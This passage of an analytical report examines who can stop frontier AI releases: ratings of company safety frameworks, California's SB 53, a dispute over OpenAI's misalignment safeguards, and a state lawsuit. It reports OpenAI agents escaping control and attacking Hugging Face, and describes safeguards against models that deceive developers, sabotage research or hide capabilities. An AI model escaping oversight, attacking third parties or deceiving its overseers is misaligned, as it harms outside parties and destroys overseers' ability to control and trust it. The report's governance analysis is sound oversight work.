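OpenAI also scored 90 percent for having an advisory committee, the SAG, and 50 percent for a "challenge function" that can push back on management. Stelling and colleagues gave the 50 percent despite a clause that lets leadership decide without the SAG. Coggins and colleagues used the same clause to show how much freedom the chief executive has. The first score measures whether an adviser exists and the second whether it can stop anyone, so a reader who saw only the 90 percent would get the wrong idea about who has the final say.

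On Stelling and colleagues' scale, a 75 means that "implementation appears thorough", but they looked only at frameworks, which can't show whether anyone implemented them. They acknowledge this. Their method would score a company too high if it wrote detailed promises and ignored them, and too low if its safety chief had quietly stopped several launches using an unwritten power.

Companies behind the frontier may have the strongest incentive to write good safety documents without intending to follow them. On 16 of the 65 criteria, a company outside the five leading developers got the best score. Stelling and colleagues suggest that such companies may face less pressure to keep their promises. A company gives up nothing in the near term by promising to stop at a level of capability that none of its models will soon reach.

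### Grades from a panel

Seven experts graded nine companies from A to F in six areas for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). They used evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026, including frameworks, test results, research and a survey of the companies. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer the survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

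Anthropic received a B for governance and accountability, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+ and Alibaba Cloud a D-. The other four companies failed. This area also covers how companies treat whistleblowers, so the grades don't only measure who can stop a release. In its written advice, the Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI remove leadership's ability to override the SAG. It also found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a deployment independently of executives.

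The panel and SaferAI both put Anthropic first on governance, but they disagree about xAI. SaferAI scored it slightly above Meta and Google DeepMind, while the panel gave it a failing grade. They probably disagree because they counted different things. SaferAI, for example, gave xAI 75 percent for its written whistleblower protections. According to the panel's report, xAI had no procedure connecting a breached threshold to a decision about release, which made its thresholds "effectively non-binding".

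A company's grade can also rise after it weakens a commitment. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), Anthropic got a C+ for its safety framework. Two months later it dropped its pledge to pause, and in the summer the Future of Life Institute gave it a B-, even though the summer report criticised this retreat and urged Anthropic to reverse it. The panel may have thought that the new Risk Reports and outside reviews were worth more than the pledge, or a third of a grade may be noise among seven reviewers. Outsiders can't tell, because each reviewer chose how to weigh the evidence and the individual grades are confidential. But someone judging by the grade would have concluded that Anthropic's leaders had become more constrained, when the company had recently given up its firmest commitment.

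The institute campaigns on AI risk, and it chose the evidence and the panel. One panellist, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, the advocacy group whose lawyer had publicly criticised Anthropic's rewrite. The panel also included academics who don't work for campaign groups, and the grades may still be right, but the possible bias is a reason to rely more on the specific findings than on the letter grades.

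### Whether companies kept their promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores 16 companies on public evidence that they kept eight promises from 2023. The average score was 53 percent, and OpenAI had the highest at 83 percent. For the promise to protect model weights from theft, the average was only 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero.

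The 53 percent figure measures public evidence of compliance, which can differ from the share of promises kept because a company may have good reasons not to describe its security in public. A high score also doesn't show that the promises bound anyone, because companies promised things like publishing research and reporting what their models can do, which their leaders may have wanted to do anyway. To test whether a promise binds, a study would have to find cases where leaders didn't want to keep it, and public evidence rarely identifies those.

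Stelling and colleagues report that xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document that normally describes a model's test results, although it had committed to sharing such results. xAI's draft framework had set specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4's results on cyber tests exceeded. xAI removed those thresholds from the final framework, which it published in August.

xAI's leadership released Grok 4, and the final framework left out the draft thresholds that the model had exceeded. This looks a lot like a company changing a rule after its model had broken it. However, xAI may never have considered itself bound by thresholds that were only in a draft, and it is unclear whether the people who removed them knew or cared about Grok 4's results.

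### Interviews with ethics staff at technology companies

Two interview studies give some idea of what it is like to raise an objection inside a company, which can't be learned from rating the text of safety documents. Both studies appeared before any AI company had published a safety framework.

Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*, interviewed people in industry who worked on making AI systems fairer and more accountable. They found that companies mostly acted in response to outside pressure, such as bad press or the prospect of regulation, and that much of the work depended on individuals who took it on by their own initiative.

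For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues spoke to workers whose job was to bring AI ethics into products. The workers said official policies had little connection to what product teams did. They struggled to get attention for ethics in companies organised around launches, and they couldn't easily express their concerns in the numbers managers used to judge success. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they relied on. Workers who raised problems took personal risks, especially those from marginalised groups.

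Staff who have to compete with a launch for their colleagues' attention are unlikely to have the power to stop it. They sometimes persuade a product team to change something, but the team can refuse.

These findings apply only partly to frontier AI companies. The SAG's written role in each major release gives its members a place in the process that many of the interviewed workers lacked. Frontier companies also compete hard for safety researchers, who can threaten to leave. But reorganisation and personal risk have also been problems for OpenAI's safety teams since 2024. Interviews can't establish how often any of this happens, because people with frustrating experiences may be more willing to talk.

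### What would count as proof that someone can say no

In October 2026, Rosenbacke and colleagues asked what a company would have to publish to show that somebody there could stop a dangerous model. By their definition, control requires identifiable people who can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and prevent or interrupt the action in time, and who must answer for it if they don't. They want any company that claims to have such control to supply four things:

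- a decision owner, meaning a named person and not a committee or job title
- the date on which the arrangement came, or will come, into force
- a number that somebody else can measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge
- a stop that someone has used, or has tested while independent observers watched, or else an admission that neither has happened.

The number of decisions that changed after a challenge is a better sign of whether anyone listens than the number of times work stopped. A company that often halts work may have vigilant staff, or it may have let problems build up for too long.

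OpenAI's release of Astra would fail this test. The company gave a date and published how often the model refused dangerous requests, but those figures describe only the model. It didn't name the person who approved the release or report whether anyone had challenged it. Anthropic would do better at identifying who decides, because its policy has assigned approval to two officeholders whose names are public. To pass, it would also have to report how often a challenge had changed a decision and whether the Responsible Scaling Officer had ever refused approval.

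The test is attractive because a company could answer it without revealing how its models work or agreeing to slow down. "We have not yet stopped anything" would be an acceptable reply. The test also makes vague answers easy to spot.

The main weakness of the test proposed by Rosenbacke and colleagues is that nobody has shown that companies which pass it make safer decisions. They support it with fifty older mechanisms, from football referees to the cord that lets any Toyota worker halt the production line. They chose the examples themselves and listed rules that lasted, so we can't learn from the list how many similar rules achieved nothing. They concede that all fifty mechanisms dealt with something slower than frontier AI.

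A company could also pass the test without giving up much control. It could name a senior person who always agrees with the chief executive, or stage a test of the stop on a day when stopping would cause little disruption. Even a regulator with real powers may not use the strongest one when it matters. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the Swiss bank Credit Suisse, whose supervisor worried about it for years and used many of its powers, but never the most drastic, before the bank collapsed in 2023.

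Naming one person as responsible may make that person behave worse. Surgeons whose death rates become public can improve their figures by turning away the sickest patients, and an executive who expects personal blame might choose whatever is easiest to defend. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose judging how the decision was made instead of how it turned out, though they admit this only reduces the problem. Three of them work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they could benefit if companies adopted the idea.

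### Where the methods agree, and the missing record

Coggins and colleagues, Stelling and colleagues, and the Future of Life Institute's panel all concluded that the frameworks leave executives a great deal of discretion and that independent checks on them are weak or missing. Because all three relied heavily on the same documents, their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent findings would be. If OpenAI's board were much tougher in private than the company's framework suggests, all three could have missed it. The interviews provided separate evidence of a similar gap between policy and practice, but among staff with a different job.

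None of these studies documents a case in which a safety body at a frontier company advised against a release and leadership overruled it. They also lack basic figures, such as how many recommendations the SAG made in a year and how many of those leaders rejected. Even a rejection rate of zero would be hard to interpret, because leaders might be following good advice, or the SAG might be recommending only what it expects them to accept.

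Better records would help separate these explanations. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that a company write down each challenge before it makes the decision, along with the name of anyone who overrides a warning, and that an independent supervisor read the full record. The supervisor could then see whether advisers ever recommend something unwelcome.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Those evaluators could collect such figures without exposing technical secrets, but they might not be free to publish the figures. Stelling and colleagues assessed twelve companies, and all of them scored zero on whether they promise not to interfere with what outside evaluators report.

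## Laws and agreements that reach leadership

A company can stop an embedded evaluator from publishing a finding, but it can't change a state law or a court order. Its safety document is voluntary at first, but can become binding if a law requires the company to follow it or if the company promises a public official that it will. A company can also be sued for misleading the public about its safety practices, wherever it made the claims. California, where OpenAI is based, has tried all three approaches.

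### What Senate Bill 53 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Its heaviest duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model using over 10^26 computing operations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires each of these companies to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which makes following its own policy a legal duty.

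SB 53 defines a risk as catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with weapons, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework addresses much larger harms.

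SB 53 requires the framework to describe how the company approaches ten subjects, but lets the company choose the approach. The subjects include capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, and how the company reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. A framework could apparently satisfy the law by stating that the chief executive looks at the test results and then decides. The law therefore doesn't give OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) a veto, but OpenAI can face a financial penalty for skipping a step it promised to take.

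Companies can still amend their frameworks, and they have 30 days to publish a material change and a justification for it. There is no waiting period, so a company could in principle change a rule, release a model the next day and explain the change weeks later. Anthropic's policy is stricter, as it requires the company to publish a new version by the day it takes effect. SB 53 also makes a quiet change riskier by requiring a large developer to publish a summary by the time it releases a new model. The summary must cover its risk assessments, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators, and the other steps it took to fulfil its framework.

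The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether a large developer is following its framework. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

#### Penalties and who can sue

A violation of California's frontier AI law can cost a company up to $1 million, depending on its severity. Violations include failing to comply with the company's own framework, according to a bill analysis from the California Legislature. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Customers and campaign groups can complain about a breach but can't sue the company under this law.

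According to another analysis from the California Legislature, lawmakers reduced the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million late in the process. One million dollars is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company just large enough for the law's heaviest duties to apply, and a much smaller share for OpenAI or Anthropic. The lowest outside estimate of what OpenAI spent on computing to investigate the Hugging Face attack was four times the maximum fine. A single fine is therefore unlikely to make leadership give up a profitable launch, although a finding that the company broke the law might hurt it more than the fine.

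#### Protection for employees

SB 53 protects certain employees who have reasonable cause to believe that their company has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger to the public through catastrophic risk. The company must not retaliate against them for reporting this to the attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report internally.

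Unlike the public, these employees can sue. According to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead*, if an employee shows that a violation more likely than not occurred, the company must prove that it had independent, legitimate reasons for its actions. The court can also make the company pay the employee's legal fees.

SB 53's protection fits some of OpenAI's disputes better than others. Two employees reportedly warned executives about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face breach. They told people on the law's list, so they might have a claim if OpenAI punished them for it. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni say that OpenAI dismissed them over their contact with outside organisations. Groups such as METR aren't on the list, so an employee who takes a concern to one of them first may have no protection under the law.

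### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

About six weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking it. The accusation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model OpenAI had released that month. In the model's safety report, OpenAI said this was the first launch it was treating as High in cybersecurity, "activating the associated safeguards". OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level and applied the label as a precaution.

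The clause at issue in the Preparedness Framework calls for safeguards against misalignment when a company uses a High-cybersecurity model internally on a large scale. These safeguards are meant to catch a model that deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place before release.

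OpenAI replied that the group had misread the clause. The company said it needs these safeguards only when high cyber capability comes "in conjunction with" the ability to work independently for long periods, and it believed this model lacked that ability. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify its intention in the safety report.

That concession helps OpenAI legally. If reasonable people can read the clause either way, the company can argue that it complied and that it made its statement about "activating" safeguards in good faith. But OpenAI published its clarification in the launch report for the model the clause applied to. Choosing the more convenient reading then has much the same effect as amending the rule without following the amendment process.

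The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* treats the case as part of a pattern in which commitments "seem to give way" when they conflict with releasing a model. Neither the Midas Project, which looks for violations, nor OpenAI is a neutral reader of the framework. A court could settle what the framework means, or the attorney general could announce a view, but neither had publicly done so by December 2026.

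The disagreement came up again in July, after two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, attacked Hugging Face. Experts questioned whether OpenAI had properly put the same safeguards in place for large-scale internal use, according to Fortune (2026). This time the doubt was about internal use, which is the situation the clause was written for.

### OpenAI's framework for regulators

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework to meet SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice. OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach, which includes "internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements". The newer document applies the relevant parts of that approach to particular legal duties.

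It is unclear whether OpenAI must legally follow its Preparedness Framework or only the newer document it wrote for SB 53. The company could argue that only the newer document is binding. California could answer that SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks, and that the Preparedness Framework fits this definition. The newer document also refers readers to Appendix B, which arguably makes that appendix part of it.

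Even if California won on this point, the SAG would gain little authority, because a chief executive who overruled it would still be complying with Appendix B.

The table gives a rough view of which promises the state could enforce.

| Type of promise | Possible legal basis | Main difficulty for the state |
|---|---|---|
| A rule in the Frontier Governance Framework | SB 53's duty to comply | Showing that the wording is definite enough to break |
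| A rule only in the Preparedness Framework | The same duty | Showing that SB 53 covers this document too |
| A practice described only in a blog post | Laws against misleading statements | Showing that OpenAI claimed something untrue |
| A commitment to an attorney general | The agreement itself | Proving a breach from outside the company |
| Computing power for safety research, such as the 2023 pledge | Probably none under SB 53, unless the framework includes it | Finding a duty at all |

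OpenAI's recent promise to train its most advanced models without live internet access belongs in the blog post row. OpenAI could openly abandon the practice without breaking SB 53. It would face greater legal risk if it abandoned the practice while still claiming to follow it.

### The agreements behind OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI changed its corporate structure in October 2025, after negotiating with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, where it is incorporated. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), California Attorney General Rob Bonta said that his office had investigated for a year and a half and had won concessions to make sure that OpenAI used its charitable assets for their intended purpose and that "safety will be prioritized".

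The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) already had a role in delaying releases under OpenAI's own rules. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that considers the company's restructuring a major loss for the public, describes the SSC as a committee of the nonprofit with a duty only to the mission. It oversees safety and security in "model development and deployment" across the nonprofit and the companies the nonprofit controls. According to the campaign, the SSC "supposedly" has an effective right to approve the commercial company's actions, including the power to halt a release.

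The campaign also points out that directors can't consider stockholders' financial interests in these decisions. This partly answers the worry that most of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial company's board. But a director who refused to halt a dangerous model because the delay would cost investors money would rarely have to give that reason, since they could say that they found the safeguards adequate.

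Enforcement is up to the attorneys general, because OpenAI made its commitments to them. Campaigners can only ask them to act. The Economic Security Project describes a coalition's request that Bonta evaluate whether the foundation was keeping its commitments and overseeing its assets independently. The coalition wanted an answer before OpenAI sold shares to the public.

An attorney general could probably insist that the SSC exists, has the promised powers and gets the information it needs. It would be much harder to show that the committee was obliged to stop a particular model. The agreements help a committee that wants to confront the chief executive, because its powers no longer depend on the company's discretion, but they don't help much if the committee is content to approve the company's models.

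### Other laws and a voluntary accord

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on companies that make the most capable general-purpose models, and these companies can sign the code of practice to help show that they meet those duties. The code describes who should do what in more detail than SB 53 does. Under the code, companies should assign oversight of severe risks, for example to a board committee, and make particular executives responsible for managing them. Other staff should support and monitor that work, and someone should assure the board that it is adequate.

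If a company followed the code closely, its board would no longer get information about a model only from the person who wanted to release it. But the code doesn't give a safety adviser a veto, and companies can adapt the roles to their own structure.

In an August 2025 letter, OpenAI (2025) asked California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed a parallel framework such as the EU code, or had made a safety agreement with a US federal agency. This would have avoided duplicate paperwork, but it could also have left California with less power to enforce the specific promises companies make to the public.

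New York has passed a law on frontier AI, the RAISE Act, and Illinois has passed another, SB 315. Like SB 53, both deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The RAISE Act cannot be enforced until it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is voluntary and has no legal force. NDTV Profit reported that it covers internal controls and outside auditors. A company that ignored it would face political embarrassment at most. But a company that falsely told the public it was keeping the accord's safety promises might break SB 53's rule on misleading statements, which isn't limited to statements about a company's own framework.

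#### Outside evaluators inside the companies

OpenAI's and Anthropic's promises to let outside evaluators work on their premises are also mostly voluntary. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe its approach to using third parties and to disclose how much they were involved in assessing a new model. A company that used none could comply by saying so. But if it promised on-site evaluators in the framework the law requires, it would have to keep the promise or publish an amendment and a justification.

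Evaluators chosen for their independence from a company may have less legal protection than its employees. Lawmakers removed contractors from SB 53's whistleblower protections before passing the bill, and a METR researcher working at OpenAI would probably not count as an OpenAI employee.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI's commercial company over the Hugging Face attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested models under strict control while ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak.

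According to the complaint, OpenAI had told the attorney general's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes these as self-reported cases that nobody has confirmed as 80 separate cyberattacks.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had worked extensively to understand the problem and had dealt constructively with the attorney general, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The state disputes that OpenAI cooperated, saying the company answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*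 (2026) reported that the full extent of the problem remains unknown because, the state says, OpenAI hasn't answered its detailed questions.

#### Why the state used older laws

California's two claims are for unfair competition and public nuisance, although SB 53 was in force when the attack happened. The state therefore hasn't needed to show that the attack was a reportable incident under SB 53. That would have been difficult, because the state had already said that the attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

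SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception by a model counts if it materially increases catastrophic risk, unless it happens in a test designed to elicit it. Lawmakers narrowed some of these categories late in the legislative process to incidents that cause actual harm. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, said Governor Gavin Newsom had been wrong to veto Wiener's broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024.

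OpenAI has a separate duty to follow its framework, and the reporting threshold doesn't determine whether it did. The state could still bring a case for breach of that duty, but it would have to argue about which document applies and what its vague clauses mean. A claim about misleading assurances can instead draw on anything OpenAI told the public.

The older laws carry smaller penalties per violation. Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, so with two defendants the state would need to prove 200 violations to match one maximum penalty under SB 53. He also wants a judge to order OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and change its practices, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

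A court order would constrain leadership more than any fine in these laws. If a judge ordered OpenAI to monitor every test of a dangerous model, executives couldn't reinterpret the requirement on their own or drop it when a competitor caught up. They would have to persuade the judge to change it.

By December 2026, no court had ruled on the state's allegations, and California had apparently not penalized any company under SB 53. At least eight other states were suing OpenAI, but over alleged harm to ChatGPT users, so those cases don't test its safety framework.

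### Whether law strengthens the promises or shrinks them

Supporters can argue that laws like SB 53 give safety staff more influence over executives. A safety officer who could object in 2025 that a launch would break company policy can now add that it might break the law, which gives the company's lawyers a reason to get involved. Someone at the company also has to approve a public account of how it followed its framework, and may hesitate if a colleague could dispute that account to the attorney general.

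The launch of GPT-5.3-Codex is a small piece of evidence for this. OpenAI clarified the misalignment clause in the report released with the model, before the Midas Project complained. Someone at the company had presumably noticed the gap between the clause and what OpenAI was doing, and thought it needed explaining. But OpenAI explained the gap instead of adding the safeguard, so any influence the law had was only on what the company wrote.

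Others worry that SB 53 will lead companies to promise less. The law penalises a company for breaking its own rules but sets almost no minimum for what those rules must contain, so a vague framework carries the least legal risk. A company that promised to pause at a certain threshold would risk a penalty if it carried on, while a competitor that promised only to "consider appropriate measures" would not.

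Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect. If it had kept the pledge and then failed to pause, it could have faced legal action from the attorney general as well as criticism. The timing fits the worry that legal liability discourages companies from keeping such pledges in their policies, but it is weak evidence, because Anthropic gave competition as its reason and had been loosening related rules since 2024.

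There is also evidence against the worry. OpenAI moved persuasion out of its Preparedness Framework in 2025, yet its Frontier Governance Framework covers "harmful manipulation", one of the four risks that the EU code requires companies to address. A legal standard that sets some requirements of its own seems to have brought back a subject that OpenAI had chosen to drop.

In August 2026, OpenAI called on California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring companies to monitor models during training and testing for attacks on third parties, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. OpenAI had a self-interested reason to support this rule. After the Hugging Face incident, it was already adding such monitoring at considerable cost, and a legal requirement would have made its competitors pay for it too. But a legal requirement also removes an excuse that both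 Anthropic and OpenAI have used, that a safeguard is too costly for one company to adopt alone.

For now the worry about shrinking promises looks stronger than the hope of leverage, at least for SB 53. The law enforces whatever a company chooses to write, the fines are small, and nobody has yet paid one. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describes how detailed frameworks should be as one of the choices that California still has to make. The report, which the Carnegie Endowment published with a large group of contributors, calls SB 53 a critical first step that lets companies design their own practices while the government checks them. (Contributors have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the state office that receives incident reports, so several of them now have a stake in the answer.)

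California could require every framework to specify who can stop a release, and require leaders to tell the board before launch when they reject safety advice. A company would then gain nothing by leaving those rules out, and an executive who broke them would be breaking the law. Current frameworks are weakest in these areas, so more detail would help most there.
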